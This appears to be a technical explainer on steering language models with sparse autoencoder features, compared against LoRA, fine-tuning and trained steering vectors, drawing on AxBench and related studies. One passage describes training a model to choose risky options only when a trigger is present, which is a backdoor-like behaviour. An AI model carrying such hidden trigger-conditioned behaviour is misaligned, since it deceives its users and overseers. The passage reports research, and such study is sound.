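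In the earlier example, the wedding feature had encoder direction $(1, -0.75)$ and decoder direction $(1, 0)$. For the token about a wedding party, with activation $(4.2, 1.6)$, the neuron computes $4.2 - 1.2 = 3$ and writes $(-3, 0)$. For the token about a party without a wedding, with activation $(1.2, 1.6)$, it computes $1.2 - 1.2 = 0$ and writes nothing. Clamping to a value $c$ adds a constant $c\,d_i$ to what this neuron writes.

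The extra neuron reads the residual stream directly, so it does not fit into one of the model's existing MLPs, whose neurons read a normalised activation. For activations of 4,096 numbers, it needs 8,193 parameters, or 8,194 with a JumpReLU threshold, all taken from the SAE.

Wu and colleagues trained a similar neuron by gradient descent, but theirs uses the same vector to read and write. In the example, such a neuron would also weaken the party feature, as projection removal does. A separate encoder direction avoids this if it measures the feature accurately.

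### How LoRA differs

A rank-1 LoRA update also writes along a single direction. It adds $u v^\top$ to a weight matrix, so for an input $z$ the layer's output changes by $u\,(v^\top z)$. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *One Offset, Many Models*, stress that the rank is the number of directions an update writes along, and that the amount written along each still depends on the input, so the change is not a constant vector. Unlike the ablation neuron, LoRA has no threshold, so this amount varies linearly with the layer's input and can be positive or negative.

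Fine-tuning fits $u$ and $v$ to the developer's task, whereas SAE training fixes the encoder and decoder directions before anyone has chosen a task.

Xu and colleagues write three kinds of intervention in a common form. In the table, $h$ is the input to a linear layer with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, $m$ is the strength, and $r$ is the rank. The last column gives the counts for a layer with 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and a LoRA rank of 8.

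| Form | Output of the layer | Change in the activation | Parameters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local weight update | $(W + m\,\Delta W)h + (b + m\,\Delta b)$ | $m(\Delta W h + \Delta b)$ | $d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}} + d_{\text{out}}$ | 58,724,352 |
| LoRA | $(W + mBA)h + b$ | $mBAh$ | $d_{\text{in}}r + r\,d_{\text{out}}$ | 147,456 |
| Steering vector | $Wh + (b + m\,\Delta b)$ | $m\,\Delta b$ | $d_{\text{out}}$ | 4,096 |

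They then compared how the three respond as $m$ varies, using one layer each of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each question they had two matched answers, $A_p$ with the target concept and $A_n$ without it. Their two measures were

$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P(A_p)}{P(A_n)}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P(A_p) + P(A_n)}{1 - P(A_p) - P(A_n)}$$

where the probabilities are those the model gives to each answer. Preference measures how far the model favours the concept, and utility is meant to measure whether it can still do the task.

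The curves had similar shapes for all three forms. Preference rose roughly in proportion to $m$ near zero, then levelled off. Utility was highest near $m = 0$ and fell in both directions. Xu and colleagues explain this by supposing that ordinary activations occupy a limited region of the space, and that later layers work less well on activations outside it. Formulas based on this idea fitted most of the curves closely, but the one for preference has nine adjustable parameters, so a close fit is weak evidence for the explanation. The utility measure counts only two reference answers, so it can fall when a model gives a good answer in different words.

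Methods with similar curves can still differ in strength. On a test where models had to pick the psychopathic answer, Gemma 2 9B scored 50 per cent without steering and 53 per cent with a difference-in-means vector. It scored 97 to 99 per cent with vectors trained by gradient descent, 99 to 100 per cent with LoRA, and 100 per cent with local weight updates. A single added vector came close to a weight update only when it was trained by gradient descent. Xu and colleagues did not test SAE directions.

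Similar outputs also don't imply similar computation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared steering with the change in activation that occurs naturally when a model switches tasks. In one Qwen setting, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change and had 54 per cent of the reference effect. In one Llama setting, it was 26 times as long and had 82 per cent of the effect. Steering at the natural scale had very little effect. The steered models reached the target answers without reproducing the activations that normally accompany them.

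### What each approach can express

A change to the activations does not have to be a fixed vector. It can be a trained function of the activation, and Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out when such a function can reproduce fine-tuning. They analysed the gated MLP found in most current models:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_d\,m, \qquad m = \phi(a_g) \odot a_u, \qquad a_g = W_g h, \quad a_u = W_u h$$

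Here $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $m$ is now the vector of hidden values. If steering shifts the input by a small $\Delta h$, the output changes by approximately

$$W_d\big[\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (W_g\,\Delta h) + \phi(a_g) \odot (W_u\,\Delta h)\big]$$

If fine-tuning makes small changes to the three matrices instead, the output changes by approximately

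$$(\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\big[\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (\Delta W_g\,h) + \phi(a_g) \odot (\Delta W_u\,h)\big]$$

The expressions in brackets have the same form. The term $(\Delta W_d)\,m$ has no counterpart when steering acts before the MLP, but a shift applied after the MLP can supply it, because such a shift can add any vector to the MLP's output.

Adila and colleagues recommend intervening on the output of the whole block, after the MLP's output has joined the residual stream. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output was only about 40 to 70 per cent as large as the block's output. An adapter (a small trained module) that reads the block's output has direct access to what attention and earlier layers contributed, unlike one that reads only the MLP's output. This helps only if the shift depends on what the adapter reads. A fixed vector gives the same sum whether it is added to the MLP's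 output or to the block's output, so this is no reason to prefer either place for subtracting a constant multiple of a decoder direction.

Each approach can also do things the other cannot. For example, a simplified layer might compute $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for a single number $x$, when the developer wants $2x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The desired outputs are −2 for an input of −1 and 3 for an input of 1.

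- Fine-tuning the output weight gives $x + a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. For an input of −1 the result is −1 whatever $a$ is, because the original $x$ passes through unchanged.
- A linear adapter on the output gives $b\,(x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x))$. Setting $b = 2$ corrects the first case but gives 4 in the second, because the adapter scales both terms together.
- Subtracting a constant of 1 gives −2 in the first case and 1 in the second.
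- Fine-tuning and the linear adapter together give $b\,(x + a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$, which is correct when $b = 2$ and $a = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

The example holds the nonlinear part fixed. Full fine-tuning can also change the weights in that part and in every other layer, so the limits are looser in practice.

This result led Adila and colleagues to train LoRA and an activation adapter at the same time, which they call joint adaptation. At first the two learned nearly the same directions and combining them helped little, so they forced the adapter to write only in directions perpendicular to LoRA's. This constrained version was best or tied for best in five of nine combinations of model and task, but its lead was never more than 0.6 percentage points. The largest gain they report, 3.8 points, is over rank-8 LoRA on a set of yes-or-no questions, where rank-16 LoRA came within 0.1 points of the joint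 method. On a pronoun-resolution test, rank-16 LoRA beat the joint method by 5 points in one model.

Adila and colleagues' activation adapters alone came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average, with at most 0.04 per cent as many trainable parameters. But these adapters were trained functions of the activation, applied at every layer. When they trained one vector per layer instead, the average shortfall was 1.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the model. An SAE decoder direction is more restricted still, because it isn't trained for the task and developers usually apply it at a single layer. Adila and colleagues also warn that their theory may fail for large changes, which SAE steering often uses.

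### When fine-tuning acts like a constant vector

Fine-tuning can produce changes that depend on the input, but the changes it produces don't always depend on it much. Wang and colleagues studied cases in which a model learns something that its training examples only imply. For instance, they trained Gemma 3 12B to choose the risky option in scenarios that never used the word "risky", and the model then described itself as a risk-taker.

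To find out what LoRA had learned, the experimenters trained it on the MLP of a single layer and recorded the vector it added at 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so at almost all of these positions LoRA was adding approximately a multiple of the same vector, though the size and sign could differ. Adding a constant vector extracted from LoRA also produced the behaviour, but less reliably. On the tasks where LoRA generalised at all, vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as LoRA. In two of those tasks, the experimenters added the vector only at certain code names, which a bias could not do because it is added at every token.

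A constant vector can cause behaviour that depends on the prompt. In another task, the model was supposed to choose the risky option only if the prompt contained a trigger. Wang and colleagues added the same vector to the last token of every prompt, and the model did this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that it picks up information from any trigger in the prompt.

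Several quite different directions can apparently produce the same behaviour, so the results above do not mean that fine-tuning finds the direction an SAE would supply. When Wang and colleagues retrained a vector for the same mathematical function with different random seeds, the vectors had low cosine similarity with one another and also differed from the difference-in-means vector.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, steered a model with a vector and fine-tuned an unsteered copy on the steered model's output. The copy's activations shifted in much the same way as the steered model's, even when the vector was a randomly chosen SAE decoder direction. The effect was weaker and less consistent with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, so the resemblance between fine-tuning and a constant vector may be partly due to LoRA's low rank. However,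 full fine-tuning does leave constant traces in some cases.

For mathematical reasoning, constant vectors recover much, and sometimes all, of the gain from fine-tuning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train either all of a model's weights or one vector per layer. On grade-school problems, both raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 66 to 87 per cent. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the vectors reached 80 per cent, LoRA 85 and full fine-tuning 86. When Sinii and colleagues trained and tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on harder problems, LoRA closed less than half of the gap between the vectors and full fine-tuning, although they say that it always closes this gap because its change depends on the input.

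Dang and Ngo looked for constant vectors in 31 models that 26 other groups had fine-tuned to answer questions by choosing from a few labels. They replaced each weight update with its average effect, a constant "offset". This offset alone gave 4.5 to 10.7 points in 20 of the 22 models that had gained 8 to 25 points from fine-tuning. But when they removed the offset and kept the rest of the update, those 22 models retained a median of 94 per cent of their gain, so the models did not depend on the offset.

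The pattern was also specific to this kind of training. Offsets from twelve models fine-tuned for other purposes, such as programming and medicine, changed the score by −2.4 to +2.0 points. Among the models that followed the main pattern, the six with the largest gains scored 11.6 to 16.1 points higher than their offsets alone did. Dang and Ngo conclude that at least this much of the gain requires a change that depends on the prompt. This conclusion may be too strong, because the offset is the constant closest to the update's average effect, and a constant trained for accuracy might score higher.

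## How are the feature, the layer and the strength chosen?

To steer with an SAE, a developer has to find a feature for the concept, pick a layer and set a strength. Training the SAE does not determine these choices, because the training loss does not measure how a direction affects what the model writes.

### Searching for a feature

The quickest way to find a wedding feature is to search the labels. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts SAEs for many open models, with labels and example passages for their features. The developer searches for "wedding", reads the passages, and discards features that respond to something else, such as parties in general or the word "ring".

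A developer can also run the model on texts with and without the concept and rank the features by how differently they activate on the two sets. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared four ranking rules in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B: the difference in average activation, the difference in how often a feature is active, a combination of the two, and the mutual information between a feature and the model's behaviour.

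Adding more top-ranked features improved steering at first, but success then levelled off or fell. In one test, Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 features and added 50 drawn at random from those ranked 50 to 150, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of the resulting sets steered Gemma better than the top 100 features did, so a high rank does not guarantee a useful feature.

These rankings measure association, which can be a poor guide to the effect of steering. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined the directions with the largest association coefficients. The typical coefficient was about 130 to 400 times the measured effect of steering, and 21 to 50 per cent of the coefficients, depending on the setting, had the wrong sign. One remedy is to use the examples only to shortlist features. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) took the features active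 across a batch of examples, steered with each decoder direction in turn, and kept the best.

### Scoring a feature by its effect on the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposed one score for how well a feature detects a concept and another for how well it produces one. Both start from a list $L_i$ of the 20 tokens with the highest values in $W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i)$, which applies layer normalisation and then the unembedding matrix to the decoder direction $d_i$. This method, called the logit lens, skips the model's later layers.

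For the input score, they take up to 100 sentences on which the feature is strongly active and collect the most strongly activating token from each in a set $T_i$. The score is the share of those tokens that are also on the list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T_i : t \in L_i\}|}{|T_i|}$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and add the decoder direction, multiplied by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then find the token on the list that the model ranks highest, and combine its rank $r$ and probability $p$:

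$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, about 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2. The factor in brackets stays close to 1 unless the token ranks very low, so the output score is roughly the probability that steering gives to the best token on the list. Computing the score requires no examples of the concept and took about six seconds per feature on one GPU.

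### Why a good detector may steer badly

Few features score highly on both measures. A feature at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated the word "school". Another feature, at layer 22, had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

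This is probably because a language model represents a word it has just read in order to predict what comes next. Amplifying the "primary" feature makes the model continue as if it had just read that word, and "school" is a common continuation. Similarly, a feature labelled "contact" made the model write "lenses". A feature active on the word "wedding" might mainly promote "dress" or "cake", in which case subtracting it would suppress those words more than "wedding" itself.

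### How much filtering helps

Arad and colleagues tested the output score on AxBench, using 1,000 pairs of a concept and a feature from two layers of Gemma 2 9B. In this benchmark, a language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero:

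$$H = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

| SAE steering result | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Published by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to AxBench's published results. Relative to their own unfiltered results, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher than AxBench's because of different instructions or an unstable judge. The order of averaging probably contributed too. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the ratings for each answer and then averages across answers. Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over five answers before taking the harmonic mean, which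 can raise the score but not lower it.

Each feature in the test stood for one concept, so filtering out features also reduces the number of concepts. If a concept's feature fails the filter, a developer who needs that concept has to find another feature. Jørgensen and Hansen, who used human-tagged forum posts to help label features, used the output score as one of several filters.

A different score ignores which tokens become more likely and measures only how much the prediction changes. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, averaged the negative log-probabilities of the $k$ most likely next tokens:

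$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top-}k} \log p_j$$

Wang and colleagues amplified each feature and kept those that changed $C_k$ most in either direction. In Gemma 2 2B, the average steering score was 0.133 without selection, 0.233 with the output score and 0.328 with their method. In Gemma 2 9B, the scores were 0.142, 0.255 and 0.289. The advantage may be overstated, because they tried several subsets of features and kept the one that steered best. The method finds features with large effects of any kind, so the developer still needs a label to know what the effect will be.

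A clear label is only weak evidence that a feature will have a strong effect. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored each SAE on interpretability (how well a language model could predict its activations from its labels) and on how well it steered. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better about 65 per cent of the time.

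### Predicting steerability from geometry

Scoring features by effect requires running the model for every feature. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, asked whether the decoder matrix alone could predict which features need the least steering strength. They measured how crowded each feature's neighbourhood is by its highest cosine similarity to any other decoder direction and by its neighbour density, the average similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours. They then found the smallest strength at which adding the feature's direction made the model refuse noticeably more requests.

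In one Gemma 2 2B setting with 89 responsive features, those with denser neighbourhoods tended to need less steering strength. The required strength had a rank correlation of −0.435 with neighbour density and −0.404 with maximum cosine similarity. Neighbour density accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks.

Khan and colleagues suggest that steering along a crowded direction also moves the activation along its neighbours. If two unit-length directions have cosine similarity $c$, adding $\alpha$ times one moves the activation by $\alpha c$ along the other. This lowers the required strength if the neighbours promote the same behaviour. If they do not, the extra movement could cause side effects, which the experiments did not measure.

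The relationship also appeared in Gemma 2 9B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.1 8B. It disappeared among the responsive features of a Qwen model and weakened near the end of the network. Geometry helped to rank features, so it can shorten a list of candidates, but it did not predict the strength, which still has to be found with a sweep. The experiments covered one behaviour and only amplification, so they do not show whether crowding makes a concept easier to suppress.

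### Choosing the layer

Among the layers that have an SAE, late ones tend to have the highest output scores. In Gemma 2, Arad and colleagues found that features in the first half of the network had high input scores and almost no output effect. Features in the last third showed the reverse, and those in between had low values of both.

A low output score in a middle layer does not rule a feature out, because the score is based only on the next token after a three-word prompt. A feature that changes the topic of a whole reply might not make any particular token likely at that point. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet from its middle layer, and Wang and colleagues also used layers near the middle. *Where Steering Signals Come From* also varied the layer, adding a decoder direction at several layers besides the one where the SAE was trained.

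### Choosing the strength

A strength of 8 means little without knowing how long the activations are. SAE decoder directions usually have length one, so the strength is the length of the added vector and can be expressed as a fraction of the typical activation:

$$\alpha = c\,\lVert x \rVert$$

An attempt to reproduce the Golden Gate demonstration shows how a developer can choose $c$. The experimenters wanted an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to bring up the Eiffel Tower. They searched feature labels on Neuronpedia and found 19 matches in the seven layers with SAEs. They started with the only clear match at layer 15 of 32, a feature with a highest recorded activation of 4.77.

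Strengths tried by hand gave inconsistent results across prompts. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, but its answer to a request for business ideas barely changed. At 11, it mentioned the tower in its business ideas but produced repetitive nonsense when asked who it was.

The experimenters tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts and had a language model rate the answers on the three AxBench criteria. They also recorded three measures that take less computation: how improbable each answer was under the unsteered model, what share of its three-word sequences were repeats, and whether it contained "eiffel".

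Weak steering had almost no effect. Beyond a threshold, mentions of the tower increased while fluency and instruction-following dropped abruptly. At higher strengths, the model wrote strings such as "E E E E E". The harmonic mean peaked at a steering strength of about half the typical activation length, or roughly twice the feature's highest recorded activation. The peak was narrow, and the curve was noisy even with 50 prompts.

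The experimenters tested this setting on 400 prompts not used in the sweep. The average ratings were 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of these three averages is about 1.0, but the harmonic means of the individual answers averaged only 0.44. An answer with no zero rating has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so at least 56 per cent of the answers must have got a zero on at least one rating. When the experimenters instead prompted the model to mention the tower, the score was 1.67.

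Several changes improved the results:

- Clamping the feature instead of adding a fixed amount increased mentions of the tower without reducing fluency.
- Lowering the sampling temperature (which controls how random the choice of each token is) to 0.5 and applying a repetition penalty of 1.1 made the text more fluent.
- Steering with two or eight features from several layers, with strengths chosen by an automatic search, helped only slightly.

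These settings do not explain why Claude 3 Sonnet stayed coherent with a feature at ten times its maximum, while the Llama model almost always produced nonsense at strengths above 20, about four times the maximum.

The best strength also varies between features, so Jørgensen and Hansen chose it for each one by cross-validation. Arad and colleagues used five instructions to choose the strength for each concept and five others to test it. The Eiffel Tower sweep was noisy even with 50 prompts, so using only five may often lead to the wrong strength.

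To suppress talk of weddings, a developer could run the same kind of sweep but give higher scores to answers that avoid the subject. Many of the test prompts should be unrelated to weddings, because subtracting a fixed vector changes the activations on those prompts too.

### Feature splitting

The choice of feature also depends on the size of the dictionary. A wider dictionary often replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. A related problem is feature absorption, where a broad feature stops being active in cases that a narrow feature covers. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that is not active on "short". It attributes both effects to the training objective, which favours features that are never active together over a broad feature that overlaps with narrow ones.

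A developer who ablates a wedding feature may miss passages that activate only a separate feature for wedding dresses. Liu and colleagues argue that this splitting of a concept across features also explains why ranking by activation overlooks useful features, since some of the fragments are rarely active. They add features whose decoder directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones, which raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, ranking rule and task, by between 0.02 and 4.5 percentage points.

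Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that splitting can reverse in still larger dictionaries. Suppose a model has one direction for pets in general, one for dogs and one for cats. A dictionary with room for one feature learns mostly the pet direction. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no feature covers all pets. With room for three, it can learn all three directions separately.

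This pattern appeared for words starting with "a". An SAE with 2,048 features had a feature for words starting with "ab" whose direction was about 0.85 times the specific "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the general "a" direction. Steering with it would therefore move the activation along the general direction by only about a third of the chosen strength. In the SAE with 131,072 features, a feature for the whole "a" family reappeared. Letting the smaller SAEs use more features per text removed the dip, so excessive sparsity may be the main cause of splitting.

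### Do two SAEs find the same features?

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest feature values and set the rest to zero, were less consistent across starting weights than ReLU SAEs.

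The number of features active per token strongly affects whether the same features recur when an SAE is retrained. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested three values of this number in a 70-million-parameter model, training three TopK SAEs at each. The share of features that recurred in all three SAEs was about 64 per cent with 64 active features, 56 per cent with 128, and 3 per cent with 256. These figures may be somewhat high, because every SAE was trained on the same data in the same order.

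Features in crowded neighbourhoods, which Khan and colleagues found easier to steer, were also more likely to recur. Given one feature that recurred and one that did not, the recurring feature had the more crowded neighbourhood about 82 per cent of the time. The two studies used different models, so it remains untested whether the same features are both easy to steer and likely to recur.

Features that don't recur across training runs may matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns. The unstable features also lay within regions of activation space that did recur, so different SAEs may divide the same region differently.

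Peng and colleagues found that SAE directions are more stable than the 30 per cent figure suggests. They theorise that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. About 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different data shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variation.

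The two results are compatible. Paulo and Belrose compared two large dictionaries, each with many rare features, whereas Peng and colleagues looked for the features of a small dictionary in larger ones. A small dictionary contains mostly common features, which were the most likely to reappear in another dictionary. A common concept such as weddings is therefore a safer choice for steering than a rare one.

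Peng and colleagues tested embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, but have not yet tested the residual streams that developers steer. They counted two directions as a match at a cosine similarity of 0.7. At that threshold, if both directions have length one, the second has a component of about 0.71 perpendicular to the first, so steering with matching features could still have noticeably different effects. Lim and colleagues used the same threshold and found that matched features were active on largely the same tokens, but neither study compared the features by steering with them.

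## Does it bring out a concept as well as fine-tuning does?

A developer who wants a model to bring up a concept can steer with an SAE feature or fine-tune on text that contains the concept. A fair comparison requires the same concepts, prompts and scoring for both methods. *AxBench* compared them this way in January 2025, and SAE steering did far worse than fine-tuning. Later work narrowed the gap, but on different concepts from those in *AxBench*.

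### How AxBench works

The benchmark takes its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for *Gemma Scope* features. It has 500 concepts for each of four layers: 10 and 20 in Gemma 2 2B, and 20 and 31 in Gemma 2 9B. Every concept therefore comes with an SAE feature that is supposed to represent it, which ought to favour the SAE.

The other methods learned each concept from 144 examples written by a language model, half of which contained the concept. Each method then had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to unrelated requests, such as a question about French vocabulary. For methods with an adjustable strength, the experimenters tried 14 values, chose the best one for each concept on five requests, and measured the result on five others.

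GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave the three ratings whose harmonic mean is the score. One answer that Jørgensen and Hansen published shows how this works. They steered Gemma 2 9B with a feature for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered correctly, then added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for following the request and 1 for fluency:

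$$H = \frac{3}{1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1} = 1.5$$

Steered with a feature for China, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The answer was rated 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for following the request. Its overall score was therefore 0, although the ordinary average of the three ratings is 1.

Any answer without a zero scores between 1 and 2, so the share of such answers is between half the average score and the full average.

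### The results

Three of the methods need a short explanation. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction telling the model to include the concept, and the experimenters placed it before the request. LoReFT, short for low-rank linear subspace representation fine-tuning, leaves the weights frozen and trains a small function that edits activations:

$$x' = x + R^\top(Wx + b - Rx)$$

The rows of $R$ are a few perpendicular unit vectors. LoReFT replaces the activation's values along these directions with $Wx + b$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Clamping similarly sets one SAE feature to a constant, but LoReFT learns both the directions and the values from examples. *AxBench* introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one vector for each concept and steers by adding a multiple of that vector to the activation.

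| Model and layer | Prompting | LoReFT | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | Difference-in-means | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.701 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.777 | – | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.764 | – | 0.580 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
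| Average | 0.894 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

The scores for full fine-tuning are less certain than the others because they cover only 20 concepts and only the smaller model. Prompting does not involve a layer, but its scores still differ between layers of the same model because each layer was tested on different concepts.

By the rule above, between 8 and 17 per cent of the SAE-steered answers avoided a zero, compared with 31 to 62 per cent for LoRA and 45 to 89 per cent for prompting. Most SAE-steered answers failed completely on at least one of the three criteria, even at the strength that had worked best on the first five requests.

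Prompting had a clear lead only in the larger model, Gemma 2 9B, where it scored about 0.3 more than LoReFT and almost 0.5 more than LoRA. In Gemma 2 2B, it was roughly level with LoReFT, and full fine-tuning was close behind.

### Why the trained vector did better

LoReFT, the best method after prompting, changes activations rather than weights, so the table does not show that changing weights works better. Comparing ReFT-r1 with the SAE is more useful, because both steer by adding a multiple of one vector at one layer, but they get that vector from different sources. ReFT-r1's vector scored 0.543 on average and the SAE's scored 0.165, a gap about five-sixths as large as the one between LoRA and the SAE.

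At the earlier of the two layers tested in each model, the trained vector did about as well as LoRA, scoring 0.633 against 0.637 in the 2B model and 0.630 against 0.602 in the 9B model. At the later layers, it did clearly worse than LoRA. A single added vector can therefore bring out a concept about as well as LoRA if it is trained for that purpose by gradient descent and added at a suitable layer.

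Hewitt also argues, more generally, that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than difference-in-means vectors and damage text quality less. This is because the training loss pushes ReFT-r1's vector to make the model produce answers containing the concept, whereas neither a difference-in-means vector nor a decoder direction comes from a procedure that rewards good answers.

### Why labelled examples did not rescue the SAE

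The comparison gave the other methods 144 labelled examples per concept, while the SAE had only the feature that came with the label. *AxBench* therefore also tested a version of SAE steering that used the examples to choose the feature for each concept, taking the one whose activations best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. This version's average score was 0.157, slightly lower than that of the original SAE method.

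Using the examples to choose features greatly improved concept detection, but this gain did not carry over to steering. *AxBench* measured detection as the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher value than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The features that came with the labels averaged 0.695, and those chosen with the examples averaged 0.917.

Other methods showed the same mismatch. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, scored 0.940 for detection, close to the best result. When used for steering, the probe's direction scored 0.098, lower than the SAE. The vector that detects a concept most accurately can differ from the vector that steers the model toward it, as the two-dimensional example with weddings and parties showed.

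Choosing features by their effect on the output works better. With their strictest filter, Arad and colleagues reached 0.546, not far below LoRA's 0.602 for the same layer, though their score covers fewer concepts and uses a more lenient averaging method.

Incorrect labels may also have lowered the SAE's scores. If Neuronpedia's label for a feature is wrong, the judge looks for a concept the feature never represented, and the SAE gets a zero for that concept even when steering works. *AxBench* acknowledges that its results depend on the quality of these labels.

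### Labels from forum tags

Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation in May 2026 by replacing the labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law and sports, where users tag each post by subject. A post about American baseball might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb". They labeled a feature with a tag if the feature was active mostly on posts with that tag.

The matching works as follows. For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which the feature was active, and counted the feature as present if the share exceeded a threshold. They compared this prediction with the tag on every post and computed a version of the F1 score, a standard measure of how well a classifier finds the right cases without including wrong ones:

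$$F = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + w\,\mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

TP is the number of posts with both the feature and the tag, FP the number with only the feature, and FN the number with only the tag. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a constant set to 0.001. Setting $w = 1$ gives the ordinary F1 score.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature is present on 60 of those and on 20 others. The ordinary F1 score is 0.67. Here $w$ is about 10, so each of the 20 false alarms counts as much as ten missed posts, and the score falls to 0.33. Jørgensen and Hansen reasoned that users often mention a subject in passing without tagging it. Penalizing false alarms heavily raises the threshold, so that a feature counts as present only if the post dwells on the subject.

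They discarded tags with too few posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum. They clamped each of these features in Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32, using 20 different strengths, and scored the answers with *AxBench*'s method.

With these labels, SAE steering scored much higher than *AxBench* had reported, and for several forums it matched *AxBench*'s LoRA score. Jørgensen and Hansen had tuned their settings on only seven of the forums and one of the two layers. The improvement also appeared at the other layer, so that tuning alone does not explain it.

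Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features under Neuronpedia's labels, and got scores close to those in *AxBench*. Their procedure differed from *AxBench*'s in several ways, such as using 20 requests per feature instead of ten and choosing the strength by repeated cross-validation. If those differences had caused the improvement, the random features should have scored higher too. *AxBench* also chose a separate strength for each concept, so the SAE already had that advantage. Jørgensen and Hansen mistakenly describe *AxBench* as using one strength for all features.

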